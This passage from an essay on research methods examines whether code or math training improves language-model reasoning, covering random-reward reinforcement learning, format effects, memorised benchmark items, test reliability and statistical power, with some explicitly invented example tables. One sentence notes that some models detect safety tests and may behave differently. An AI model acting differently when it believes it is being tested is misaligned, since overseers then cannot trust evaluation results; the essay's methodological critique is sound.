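Closely related models have the same problem. Meta made Code Llama by training its earlier model Llama 2 further on code, so Code Llama had more training as well as more code. Ma and colleagues came closer to a fair test in 2024 by comparing a model trained on text and code with models of the same design trained only on text. The model trained on both did better at logical, legal and scientific reasoning, among other things. However, Petty and colleagues estimate that this model was trained on about 42 billion tokens and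 the others on about 26.5 billion. With almost 60 per cent more data, it might have done better whatever the extra data contained.

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025), in *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, measured how much of an apparent advantage can come from such differences. They examined the belief that fine-tuning a model on many languages helps it handle languages it was not fine-tuned on. In their main task, the model sees two sentences containing the same word and must decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. "Date", for example, can mean an evening out or a day on the calendar. Random guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

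Goworek and Dubossarsky fine-tuned XLM-R, a model pretrained on 100 languages, either on examples from many languages or on English examples alone. The multilingual set had 122,400 examples and the English set had 15,100. In a test covering 13 languages, the multilingual version scored more than 5 points higher. When they repeated the comparison with 8,750 examples for each version, the advantage shrank to 1 point.

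The multilingual version still had the benefit of having seen examples in the languages of the test. To remove this benefit too, Goworek and Dubossarsky left one language out of the multilingual set and tested the model on that language. The version trained only on English now came out ahead:

| Fine-tuning data and test | Multilingual accuracy (%) | English-only accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All available data, 13 languages | 74.2 | 68.8 |
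| 8,750 examples each, 13 languages | 69.2 | 68.2 |
| 8,750 examples each, French left out, one of two French tests | 79.0 | 84.1 |
| 8,750 examples each, German left out, German test | 67.6 | 69.3 |

This is good evidence that the original advantage came mostly from the amount of data and from exposure to the test languages, but weaker evidence that a mixture of languages has no value of its own. Goworek and Dubossarsky suspect that the English examples were of higher quality. The multilingual examples were mostly German and French, and versions fine-tuned on German or French alone averaged only about 64 per cent on the 13-language test, against 69.2 for the mixture. The mixture therefore seems quite useful compared with German or French alone, even though it shows no benefit over English.

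One group of tests also gave the opposite result. When one sentence was in English and the other in a different language, an equally small multilingual set without French averaged 71.6 per cent, against 66.4 for English alone.

### Adding data or replacing it

A developer who trains her own models can avoid many of these problems, but she still has to decide what to compare the code with. Suppose she plans a corpus of one trillion tokens, a quarter of it code. She could train three models, whose scores on the logic puzzles are invented here:

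| Model | Text (billion tokens) | Code (billion tokens) | Puzzle accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 750 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 1,000 | 0 | 53 |
| C | 750 | 250 | 52 |

Comparing A with C measures the effect of adding code while keeping the amount of text the same, and accuracy rises by 2 points. Comparing B with C is a fixed-budget comparison, where code replaces some of the text and the total stays the same, and accuracy falls by 1 point. One researcher could truthfully report that code improves reasoning and another that it makes reasoning worse, both using model C as evidence.

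The right comparison depends on the question. A developer who has run out of good text but has plenty of code wants to know whether adding the code will help, so she should compare A with C. If she can train on only a trillion tokens and has enough text for all of them, she should compare B with C. That comparison is also the better test of whether training on code gives a model something that text does not, because model C has had a third more training than model A. Model B serves as an active control, but if its last 250 billion tokens are repetitive or badly written, code will look better than it is.

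Petty and colleagues used both designs with small models of about 374 million parameters. In the fixed-budget design, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, and the share of code ranged from none to 90 per cent. In the additive design, each mixture contained 132 billion tokens of text plus up to the same amount of code, and had a text-only counterpart with the same total number of tokens. They trained five models with different random seeds for each combination.

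They acknowledge that the fixed-budget design has a problem at the largest shares of code. At 90 per cent code, only about 13 billion tokens of text remain, and a model trained on so little English may fail a puzzle because it can't understand the question. A poor score would then be weak evidence about the effect of code on reasoning.

### Random rewards as an active control

Reinforcement learning studies usually compare a model after training with the base model. This is like testing pupils before and after a course with no control group. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provided something close to an active control by changing only the reward and keeping the rest of the training the same.

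Shao and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Before the training, it solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. In normal training, each answer to a practice problem gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding the model's most common answer, rewarding only a particular wrong answer, rewarding any answer inside the expected box, and giving rewards at random.

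| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The remaining 7.7 points are a much better guide than the full 29.1 to what the model learned from being right, though not a precise measure, because the two kinds of training may work in different ways. Anyone who had seen only the first row would probably have concluded that the model had learned a great deal of mathematics from its correct answers.

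The effect also depended heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards did little for Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, and sometimes made them worse. Even Qwen gained much less from these rewards on the 2025 AIME, a competition whose questions were newer than Qwen's training data. Its score changes ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5, and correct rewards did clearly better.

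Shao and colleagues attribute much of Qwen's gain to its existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65 per cent of answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9 per cent of those answers right, but only 28 per cent of the rest. After training with random rewards, it used code in more than 90 per cent of its answers. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent without any training. The same opening lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent.

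It is less obvious how random rewards could strengthen a good habit. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. When rewards are random, a good answer is as likely to fall below the average as above it, so the changes should cancel out over time.

Shao and colleagues think a safety limit in the algorithm upsets this balance by stopping any token's probability from rising by more than a certain proportion in one update. If the limit is 20 per cent, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Over many updates, this could favour whatever the model already tends to do.

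### The dispute over the result

Other researchers soon questioned both the size of the gains and the explanation for them. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the reported score of the base model was well below its score in official or standardised evaluations. Some trained models scored lower than their own base models had in those evaluations. Part of the gain could therefore be a format effect, a score change that comes from giving answers in the expected form. But Chandak and colleagues relied on published scores for the base models. Someone would have to run the same evaluations on the trained models to find out how much of the gain would remain.

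Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, agree that much of Qwen's gain came from adapting to the format of the test. They attribute the rest to memory. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On problems from a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these, whereas random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards leads Qwen to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

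The training algorithm also matters. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards can raise or lower performance considerably with GRPO, but leave it flat with some other algorithms, as one would expect. This broadly fits Shao and colleagues' explanation, but *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes the role of the safety limit. In its experiments, the limit affected at most 0.2 per cent of Qwen's tokens, and Qwen often improved when the limit was switched off.

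Chen and colleagues also doubt that memorised test problems explain the gains. They propose that random rewards help strong models because most of their answers are already right, so the rewards encourage fewer mistakes. As evidence, they cite a Llama model that improved with random rewards after further training on a stronger model's output. However, they report signs that both the original Llama and the stronger model had seen MATH-500. A better argument is that a smaller Qwen model gained less, even though it may also have seen MATH-500. This suggests that memorised problems aren't enough to produce the effect, but they may still contribute.

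*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that memorisation is not the whole explanation. It used newly generated arithmetic problems to compare two versions of OLMo 2, one of the models that had gained little from random rewards in the original study. The earlier version came from the end of main pretraining, and the later one from slightly afterwards, when the developers had switched to more carefully chosen data. Both versions were trained on the same set of answers with the same random rewards. With answers written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference in gains must come from the models.

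In another experiment, they replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and give the answer in a certain form. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 per cent. Random tokens can't teach arithmetic, so the training must have made something already in the model easier to use. Mao and colleagues call this dormant capability, though some of it may just be the habit of laying out an answer as instructed.

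*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause as an open question because the studies differ in their models, prompts and use of the safety limit. The control helps in judging a transfer claim whichever explanation is right, because a better answer format, a memorised solution or a strengthened habit would each raise a model's score above its base model's without the model having learned from correct answers.

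Suppose reinforcement learning on mathematics improves a model's score on legal questions by 6 points. If the same training with random rewards improves it by 5, rewarding correct answers accounts for about 1 point. Both runs used mathematics problems, so comparing them can't show whether mathematics is better than another subject. For that, the developer would need a third run of equal length with correct rewards on, say, history questions. She should also repeat all three runs on a model from another family. Shao and colleagues recommend this because large gains on Qwen can come from rewards that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", as they write in the 2026 revision of their paper.

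## Choosing tests that measure the claimed ability

Even in a fair comparison, a higher score doesn't show which ability improved. A pupil who does better on a reasoning test after a programming course may be reasoning better, but she may also have become more patient with puzzles or quicker at reading instructions. Psychologists call this problem task impurity: a test score reflects several abilities and habits besides the one in the test's name. As an equation:

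score = (a × target ability) + (b × other abilities and habits) + noise

Suppose a logic test score depends on two abilities, deduction with a weight of 0.4 and reading with a weight of 0.6, each measured from 0 to 100. A course that improves only deduction by 15 points raises the score by 6, as does a course that improves only reading by 10 points. Luck on the day of the test could also raise the score by 6 without any improvement in either ability.

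The interference score in the Simon and flanker tasks removes differences in general speed, but it still depends on how cautious people are and how they approach the task.

For language models, a sum understates the importance of answer format. Most benchmarks rely on a program to mark the answers, and a correct answer that the program can't read usually earns nothing. It is more realistic to multiply:

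score = share of answers that are correct × share that the program can read

A model that solves 60 per cent of problems but puts only half of its answers in the expected form scores about 30 per cent. Training it to use that form doubles its score to 60 per cent, but this is a format effect, because the model solves no more problems than before. Safety tests are also impure because some models detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

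### What different tests have in common

One way to deal with impurity is to use several tests whose impurities differ. If people who do well on one test of inhibition also tend to do well on two others with very different materials, what the three scores share is probably a better measure of inhibition than any one score. Psychologists call such an ability a latent variable because they infer it from the correlations between tests rather than observing it directly.

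Akira Miyake, Naomi Friedman and colleagues applied this method to executive function in 2000. They gave 137 students nine tests, three for each of three abilities: switching between tasks, updating the contents of memory, and inhibition. The inhibition tests were the Stroop task, a task in which students had to look away from a flash on a screen, and one in which they had to hold back a key press when they heard a tone. A model with three distinct but related abilities fitted the scores best, and the correlations between the abilities ranged from 0.42 to 0.63.

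Scores on the individual tests also reflected things other than the ability being tested. The Stroop score had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the latent inhibition variable. That variable therefore accounted for about 16 per cent (0.4 squared) of the variation in Stroop scores, so a study that measures inhibition with the Stroop task alone is mostly measuring something else.

In a 2018 study, Alodie Rey-Mermet, Miriam Gade and Klaus Oberauer gave younger and older adults eleven established tests of inhibition, including the Simon task and two flanker tasks. Each test gave fairly consistent scores, but scores on different tests were only weakly correlated. The best statistical model separated inhibition into two kinds, but it explained little of the variation. The researchers questioned whether inhibition is a single ability. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*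 cites their study among several that found unreliable scores, weak correlations or both, especially in tests of inhibition.

If the Simon and flanker tasks measure mostly different abilities, a bilingual advantage on the Simon task is no evidence of better inhibition in general, and the absence of an advantage on the flanker task doesn't rule out a benefit on some other test. Proponents therefore need to predict which tests will show the benefit, because "tests of inhibition" is not precise enough.

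### Large effects and poor rankings

A test can also have a large and dependable average effect, yet be bad at telling people apart. Here are the flanker effects of four invented people who took the test twice, three weeks apart:

| Person | First session (ms) | Second session (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 78 | 66 |
| Ben | 74 | 81 |
| Chloe | 82 | 73 |
| Dev | 70 | 76 |
| Average | 76 | 74 |

The misleading arrows slowed everyone down in both sessions, by almost the same amount on average, which is good evidence for the general effect. But Chloe and Ana had the largest effects in the first session and the smallest in the second, so we can learn almost nothing from one session about which of the four has the best control.

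Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) called this *The reliability paradox*. They gave people seven classic tasks twice and calculated each score's test-retest reliability, which is 1 if people's scores are perfectly consistent across the two sessions and 0 if they are unrelated. The values ranged from 0 to 0.82, and most were surprisingly low for such widely used tasks. According to *Reliability and statistical power*, researchers can demonstrate the Stroop effect, for example, with quite small samples, yet its test-retest reliability is often low.

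A task on which people differ little is good for showing that an effect exists but bad for comparing individuals. For example, an average effect of 30 milliseconds is easier to detect if everyone's effect is close to 30 than if some people's is zero and others' is 60. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* describes the suggestion that tasks such as the Stroop and flanker became popular partly because people differ so little on them.

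Subtracting the congruent time from the incongruent time can give a purer but much less reliable score. Suppose the two times each have a reliability of r, have a correlation of c with each other, and vary equally between people. The reliability of their difference is then (r − c) / (1 − c). With r = 0.9 and c = 0.85, this is 0.05 / 0.15, or about 0.33. Reliability falls because most of what the two times measure consistently is general speed, which the subtraction removes, while the noise in both times remains.

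*Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that poor reliability makes groups look more alike, contrary to some researchers' claim that reliability matters only for comparing individuals. Noise widens the spread of scores within each group, and the effect size g is the difference between the group means divided by that spread. If bilinguals truly had an advantage of 0.4 and the test had a reliability of 0.33, the expected g would be 0.4 × √0.33, or about 0.23.

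Unreliable tests could have hidden a bilingual advantage in small studies. But noise does not shrink the average difference in milliseconds, so a true difference should still appear with enough participants. In a review of 152 studies that Paap and Majoubi cite, interference scores did not differ between language groups among children, young adults or older adults. Poor reliability alone is unlikely to explain this result.

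Tests can be made more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports five experiments with tasks redesigned to encourage people to process the misleading information instead of ignoring it. Two of these tasks, a flanker task and a combined Simon and Stroop task, each gave reliable scores in fewer than 100 trials.

### A planning test in a study of mathematics

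A study of mathematical training shows how much one impure test can affect a claim about models. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that improve at mathematics also improve at other things. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, on about 47,000 mathematics problems.

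Huan and colleagues trained one copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained two others with supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions for one of these copies in "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and the solutions for the other without it. Because all three copies had the same starting point and the same source of problems, comparing them is much better than comparing released models.

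They then tested the copies on four mathematics benchmarks, four other reasoning benchmarks and four they classed as non-reasoning. The other reasoning tests were GPQA (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (medical examination questions). The non-reasoning tests were CoQA (conversations about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time), IFEval (following instructions) and HaluEval (telling facts from fabrications).

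| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned, thinking | Fine-tuned, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| GPQA | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
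| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

To summarise the results, Huan and colleagues proposed a Transferability Index. For each test, they calculate the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the score before training. They average these gains within each group of tests, then divide the average for the other group by the average for mathematics:

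Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

A positive index means a model that improved at mathematics also improved, on average, elsewhere. For other reasoning, the paper reports an index of 79.6 for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

The published scores are enough to check this figure. The model's relative gains were 0.354 on GPQA, 0.367 on LiveCodeBench, 5.112 on ACPBench and 0.069 on HeadQA, an average of 1.476. Its average relative gain on the four mathematics tests was 1.759. Dividing the first average by the second, as a percentage, gives an index of 83.9, slightly above the printed value. Most of the index comes from ACPBench, where the gain was about fourteen times the next largest. Huan and colleagues do not report the last two columns below, which are new calculations from the published scores.

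| Model | Printed index, other reasoning | Recalculated | Recalculated without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| Fine-tuned, thinking | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| Fine-tuned, no thinking | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |

The printed 68.6 may be a copying error, since it is also that model's score on ACPBench, the planning test. With the recalculated figure, reinforcement learning no longer has a higher index than fine-tuning with thinking. Without ACPBench, its index is clearly higher again, so including the test obscured a difference that Huan and colleagues wanted to show.

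The model with the index of 741.5 learned the least mathematics. Its average mathematics score rose by less than 5 points, and dividing by such a small gain produces a huge index. The index is therefore not good evidence of extraordinary transfer.

But 15.0 is not a reliable index, because low starting scores also inflate the mathematics gains. The base model scored only 13.0 and 9.3 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and its relative gains there were above 3. If we leave out those two tests as well as ACPBench, the index rises to 79 again. There is a better case for keeping the AIME tests than ACPBench, since AIME answers are hard to guess. But an index that changes this much with the choice of tests is a poor summary, and the scores themselves are more informative.

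### Was it a format effect?

The base model's score of 10.7 on ACPBench is strange, because random guessing on a question with four options gives 25 per cent. Kokel, Katz and colleagues at IBM describe the benchmark in *ACPBench* (2024). In a sample question from IBM's ACPBench repository, a ferry has one car on board, nine more cars are waiting at two locations, and the model must choose which of four actions is possible. The correct choice is to sail to the other location. The other three are impossible because they involve unloading a car that isn't on board or loading a car at the location where the ferry isn't.

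A model with no knowledge of ferries should therefore score well above 10.7. Evaluators can mark multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the four options, so that it always gives one of them. They can also extract the answer from the model's written output, but then an answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong. A model that could answer 65 per cent of the questions correctly but put only one in six of its answers in the expected form would score about 11.

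Kokel and colleagues' own results make this explanation more likely. They tested 22 models with two worked examples in the prompt, and the lowest average on the multiple-choice questions was 26.7 per cent. Without examples, one of these models, Granite-code 8B, scored 20 per cent on one set of topics and 17 per cent on another. It scored 28 and 31 per cent when the prompt contained two worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and on the second set it scored higher still with the examples alone. Worked examples can teach a model how to approach a question, but they also show it what an answer should look like.

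Huan and colleagues' results are also consistent with a format effect. All three trained models scored between 65 and 69 per cent, regardless of training method, and the one that had improved least at mathematics did best at planning. If better mathematics were causing better planning, we would expect the opposite order.

None of this proves that a change in format raised the scores. The paper's evaluation appendix names the software and explains that each model answered each ACPBench question once, but it does not give the number of worked examples in the prompt or describe how the software extracted the answers. It also refers to averaging ten tasks, although Kokel and colleagues' benchmark has seven, so the mix of questions is unclear. Learning to reason step by step before choosing an option could also have raised all three scores. That would be a real change in how the models solve problems,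 and the published scores can't distinguish it from a change in format. Running the base model again with a few worked examples in the prompt would help a good deal and take very little compute.

CoQA has a similar influence on the non-reasoning tests. Huan and colleagues report an index of 29.3 for reinforcement learning on these tests, but it falls to 4.6 without CoQA. A model of this size that scores only 10 per cent on questions about a passage it has been given is probably giving answers that the marking program doesn't accept, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

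Format can also make a model appear to have lost an ability. The two fine-tuned models scored 2.3 and 3.3 per cent on HaluEval, which Huan and colleagues took as evidence that fine-tuning had damaged a general ability. But telling facts from fabrications is essentially a yes-or-no task, so guessing should get about half the answers right. Scores near zero suggest that most of the answers were unreadable or missing. The drop on IFEval is more convincing, because that benchmark is meant to test whether a model follows explicit instructions, including many about the format of the answer.

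### What survives

The gains of 15.1 points on GPQA and 10.9 on LiveCodeBench are harder to dismiss. The base model was already well above chance on GPQA, and both scores are averages over three attempts at each question. Better formatting may still account for part of the gains. But the two fine-tuned models got worse on LiveCodeBench, so learning to write tidy answers to mathematics problems does not seem to be enough to improve programming.

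Reinforcement learning also left the model no worse on any of the eight tests outside mathematics. This result is useful to a developer who wants better mathematics without losing anything else, but it is a more modest claim than broad transfer, and it rests on one training run per method. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reused the problems for *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model moved in opposite directions on many tasks.

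Huan and colleagues support their experiment with a survey of released models, in which those trained with reinforcement learning again had higher indices. The survey adds less support than the number of models suggests, because the two groups had very different starting points. Seven of the nine models with supervised fine-tuning began as models that already followed instructions, while all six models with reinforcement learning began with pretraining alone. A model that has never learned to answer questions in a standard form can gain a lot just by learning to do so, while a model that already does it well can only stay the same or get worse.

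### Understated baselines

The same weakness affects much of the research on reinforcement learning. Chandak and colleagues found low base-model scores in most of the seven papers they examined, and they list several likely causes. The evaluators may have used the wrong sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, or cut off long answers too early. They may have marked the answers with a program that marked some correct ones wrong, or left out worked examples that would have shown the model the expected form. Each mistake lowers the model's score before training. If the model then learns during training to cope with the evaluators' settings, the gain looks like better reasoning.

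Some of Chandak and colleagues' comparisons set a trained model's score without worked examples against a base model's score with them. They admit that this isn't entirely fair, but argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt. This is a reasonable minimum standard. Training that fails it can still be useful, because a model that reliably answers in the right form is better than one that needs examples to do so, but nobody should describe the gain as a new reasoning ability. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and every answer, so that others can see whether a model failed to solve a problem or only failed to format the solution.

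This matters most for surprising results. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Mirage or Method?*, such as the claim that training on a single example can match training on a whole dataset. One example can hardly teach a model much mathematics, but it could easily teach the model where to put the answer.

Leaving a test's answer format out of the training data does not rule out a format effect, because a model can learn to finish its reasoning and state one clear answer from training in a different format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes training a small Qwen3 model to find counterexamples, which raised its score on MATH-500 from 13 to 65 per cent. The paper attributes the improvement to transfer because the training included neither problems from the tests nor practice with their answer formats. But supervised fine-tuning alone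 had raised the score to 55 per cent, and the starting score of 13 looks low next to the 60.4 that the larger Qwen3 model in Huan and colleagues' study achieved before any further training. The transfer may well be real, but testing the base model with worked examples would give better evidence than the contents of the training data.

In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that many didn't clearly define the ability they were meant to measure. Without a definition, a developer can't tell whether a planning benchmark measures planning or the ability to read long descriptions or answer multiple-choice questions. The review also found that only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

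### Putting together a set of tests

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on code and expects it to get better at deduction in plain English. She can guard against most of the problems above by choosing several dissimilar tests of the claimed ability, adding a format-only control, and including at least one test on which she predicts no gain.

Her tests should all require deduction but differ in everything else. One could be a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. Another could ask for a seating plan that satisfies a list of conditions, with a program to check the plan. A third could ask the model to find the contradiction in a witness's statement and explain it in a sentence. A model that had merely become better at picking one of four letters would improve only on the first test.

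For the format-only control, she trains another copy of the base model on the same number of examples. The answers are laid out in the same way, but the questions need no deduction. For example, a question might include the answer and ask the model to repeat it. She also tests the base model with two worked examples in the prompt, to see how much of the gain she can get without training.

She could use questions about capital cities as the test with no predicted gain. Training on code shouldn't teach a model the capital of Mongolia, so a higher score probably means that something other than deduction has changed. The 2004 Simon experiments included a similar check, with squares in the centre of the screen. Huan and colleagues could have used their non-reasoning tests the same way. They took the gains on those tests as a sign of broad transfer, but the jump on CoQA was also a reason to look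 at the answer format.

With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| Test | Base model | Base model with worked examples | Format-only training | Code training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice puzzles | 30 | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Seating plans | 22 | 30 | 31 | 35 |
| Witness statements | 35 | 40 | 41 | 47 |
| Capital cities (no gain predicted) | 60 | 75 | 76 | 76 |

Code training raised the score on the multiple-choice puzzles by 25 points, but format-only training raised it by 20. The remaining 5 points are a better estimate of the effect of the code. The difference is similar on the seating plans (4 points) and witness statements (6 points), and there is none on the capital cities. If the differences are larger than chance would produce, this is good evidence for a small improvement in deduction.

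If scores had improved beyond the format-only control on the puzzles alone, she should claim an improvement only on multiple-choice puzzles. She could also test a range of other models to see whether those that do well on one of the three deduction tests tend to do well on the others. Rey-Mermet and her colleagues found that tests with the same label may have little in common, and an average of unrelated scores doesn't measure any one ability.

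## How many people, training runs and questions are enough

In the invented results above, code training beat format-only training by 4 to 6 points on three tests of deduction. Whether chance could easily produce gaps of that size depends on how many questions the developer asked and how many models she trained. Psychologists face a similar question when they decide how many people to test.

### Small samples and exaggerated effects

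The power of a study is the probability that it will give a statistically significant result when a real difference of a certain size exists. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80 per cent. To compare two groups of equal size, they need about this many people in each:

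n = 15.7 / g²

A comparison of two groups needs about 15.7/g² people per group to have 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent threshold, where g is the standardised difference between the group means. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. Because g is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people. An effect of 0.5 needs 63 people per group. Pooled estimates of the bilingual advantage are closer to 0.08 or 0.06, even before correction for publication bias, and effects that small need about 2,450 and 4,360 people per group.

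The early bilingual studies were far smaller. The first Simon experiment of 2004 had 20 bilinguals and 20 monolinguals, and Costa's flanker study, the largest that Hilchey and Klein reviewed, had 100 of each. The table gives approximate figures for groups of these sizes and for groups of 63 and 2,450.

| People per group | Chance of significance if g is 0.5 | Chance of significance if g is 0.08 | Smallest effect that reaches significance |
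|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 6% | 0.62 |
| 63 | 80% | 7% | 0.35 |
| 100 | 94% | 9% | 0.28 |
| 2,450 | Nearly 100% | 80% | 0.06 |

A study with only 20 people per group can make a weak effect look strong, because an observed effect has to be at least 0.62 to reach significance. If the true effect is 0.08, every significant result in the right direction exaggerates it by a factor of nearly eight or more, and roughly a quarter of the significant results point in the wrong direction. Even if the true effect is 0.5, the significant results average about 0.83.

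Paap and Majoubi report that bilingual advantages tend to appear in studies with small samples, as we would expect if many of these advantages are exaggerations of this kind.

### When a null result is evidence

A small study that finds no difference between groups is uninformative. With 20 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.62 standard deviations either way, so an estimate of zero is compatible with a substantial advantage for either group. With 2,450 per group, the margin is 0.06, and an estimate of zero rules out any advantage that would matter in practice.

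A Bayes factor is another way to measure the evidence for no difference, by comparing how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Five heads in ten tosses has a probability of about 0.25 if the coin is fair and 0.10 if it is biased, so the Bayes factor is 2.4 in favour of the fair coin. Ten heads in 20 tosses is the same share of heads, but the Bayes factor rises to 5.7 because there are more tosses.

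Paap and Majoubi calculated Bayes factors for six studies from their laboratory. Students in these studies took a 12-point version of Raven's matrices, a non-verbal intelligence test that uses visual patterns. A factor above 1 favours the hypothesis of no difference between the language groups.

| Bilinguals | Bilingual average | Monolinguals | Monolingual average | Bayes factor for no difference |
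|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 8.76 | 55 | 8.64 | 6.45 |
| 117 | 8.21 | 104 | 8.64 | 3.42 |
| 83 | 8.16 | 50 | 9.04 | 1.27 |
| 104 | 8.20 | 62 | 8.89 | 1.32 |
| 85 | 8.86 | 84 | 8.85 | 8.32 |
| 141 | 8.99 | 133 | 9.18 | 8.86 |

All six factors favour no difference, and four exceed 3, the usual threshold for "substantial" evidence. The two weakest factors come from the studies in which monolinguals had the largest lead. This suggests that the rival hypothesis allowed for a difference in either direction, so these two factors do not support a bilingual advantage. Across all six studies, the 579 bilinguals averaged 8.53 and the 488 monolinguals 8.89. The data are therefore better evidence against a bilingual advantage than for exact equality.

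A Bayes factor also depends on the size of the difference that the alternative hypothesis predicts. If the predicted difference is large, data from a population with a true effect of 0.08 will usually favour the hypothesis of no difference. None of the six studies was large enough to distinguish an effect of 0.08 from zero. Their results are evidence against a large advantage in non-verbal intelligence among students at one American university, but they don't rule out a tiny one.

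### Thirty questions

A language model's benchmark score depends on chance in two main ways. The benchmark is only a sample of the possible questions, and the model comes from one of many training runs that the same recipe could have produced.

To deal with the choice of questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from a much larger pool that the test could have used. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error, which measures how far the score typically strays from the true success rate, is

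standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The AIME benchmark for a given year has 30 questions. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091, or about 9 points. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 18 points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 68 per cent. Two models tested on different sets of 30 questions would have to differ by about 25 points before the difference was significant.

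A paired comparison is more precise because it gives both models the same questions and measures the difference on each one. Suppose model A solves 15 of 30 questions and model B solves 18. Both solve 13, A alone solves 2, B alone solves 5, and neither solves 10. Without pairing, the standard error of B's 10-point lead is about 13 points. With pairing it is about 9, because neither model can gain an advantage from an easier set of questions. Chance could still easily produce a lead of this size.

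Asking a model each question several times reduces another source of error. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Miller works through a case in which the chance of solving a question is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Two attempts per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. For the AIME example, ten attempts per question would lower the standard error from 9.1 points to 5.8, and a million would lower it only to 5.3, because there would still be just 30 questions.

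Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated how much pairing and repeated sampling help on real benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models typically has to reach 11 points to be significant without either method. Using one of them lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Some benchmarks also have fewer independent questions than they seem to. MGSM has 2,500 mathematics questions, but they are 250 problems translated into different languages, and a model that solves a problem in French will probably solve it in German. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.9 to 1.6 points. He estimates that a typical paired comparison needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference with 80 per cent power.

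### Re-evaluating published gains

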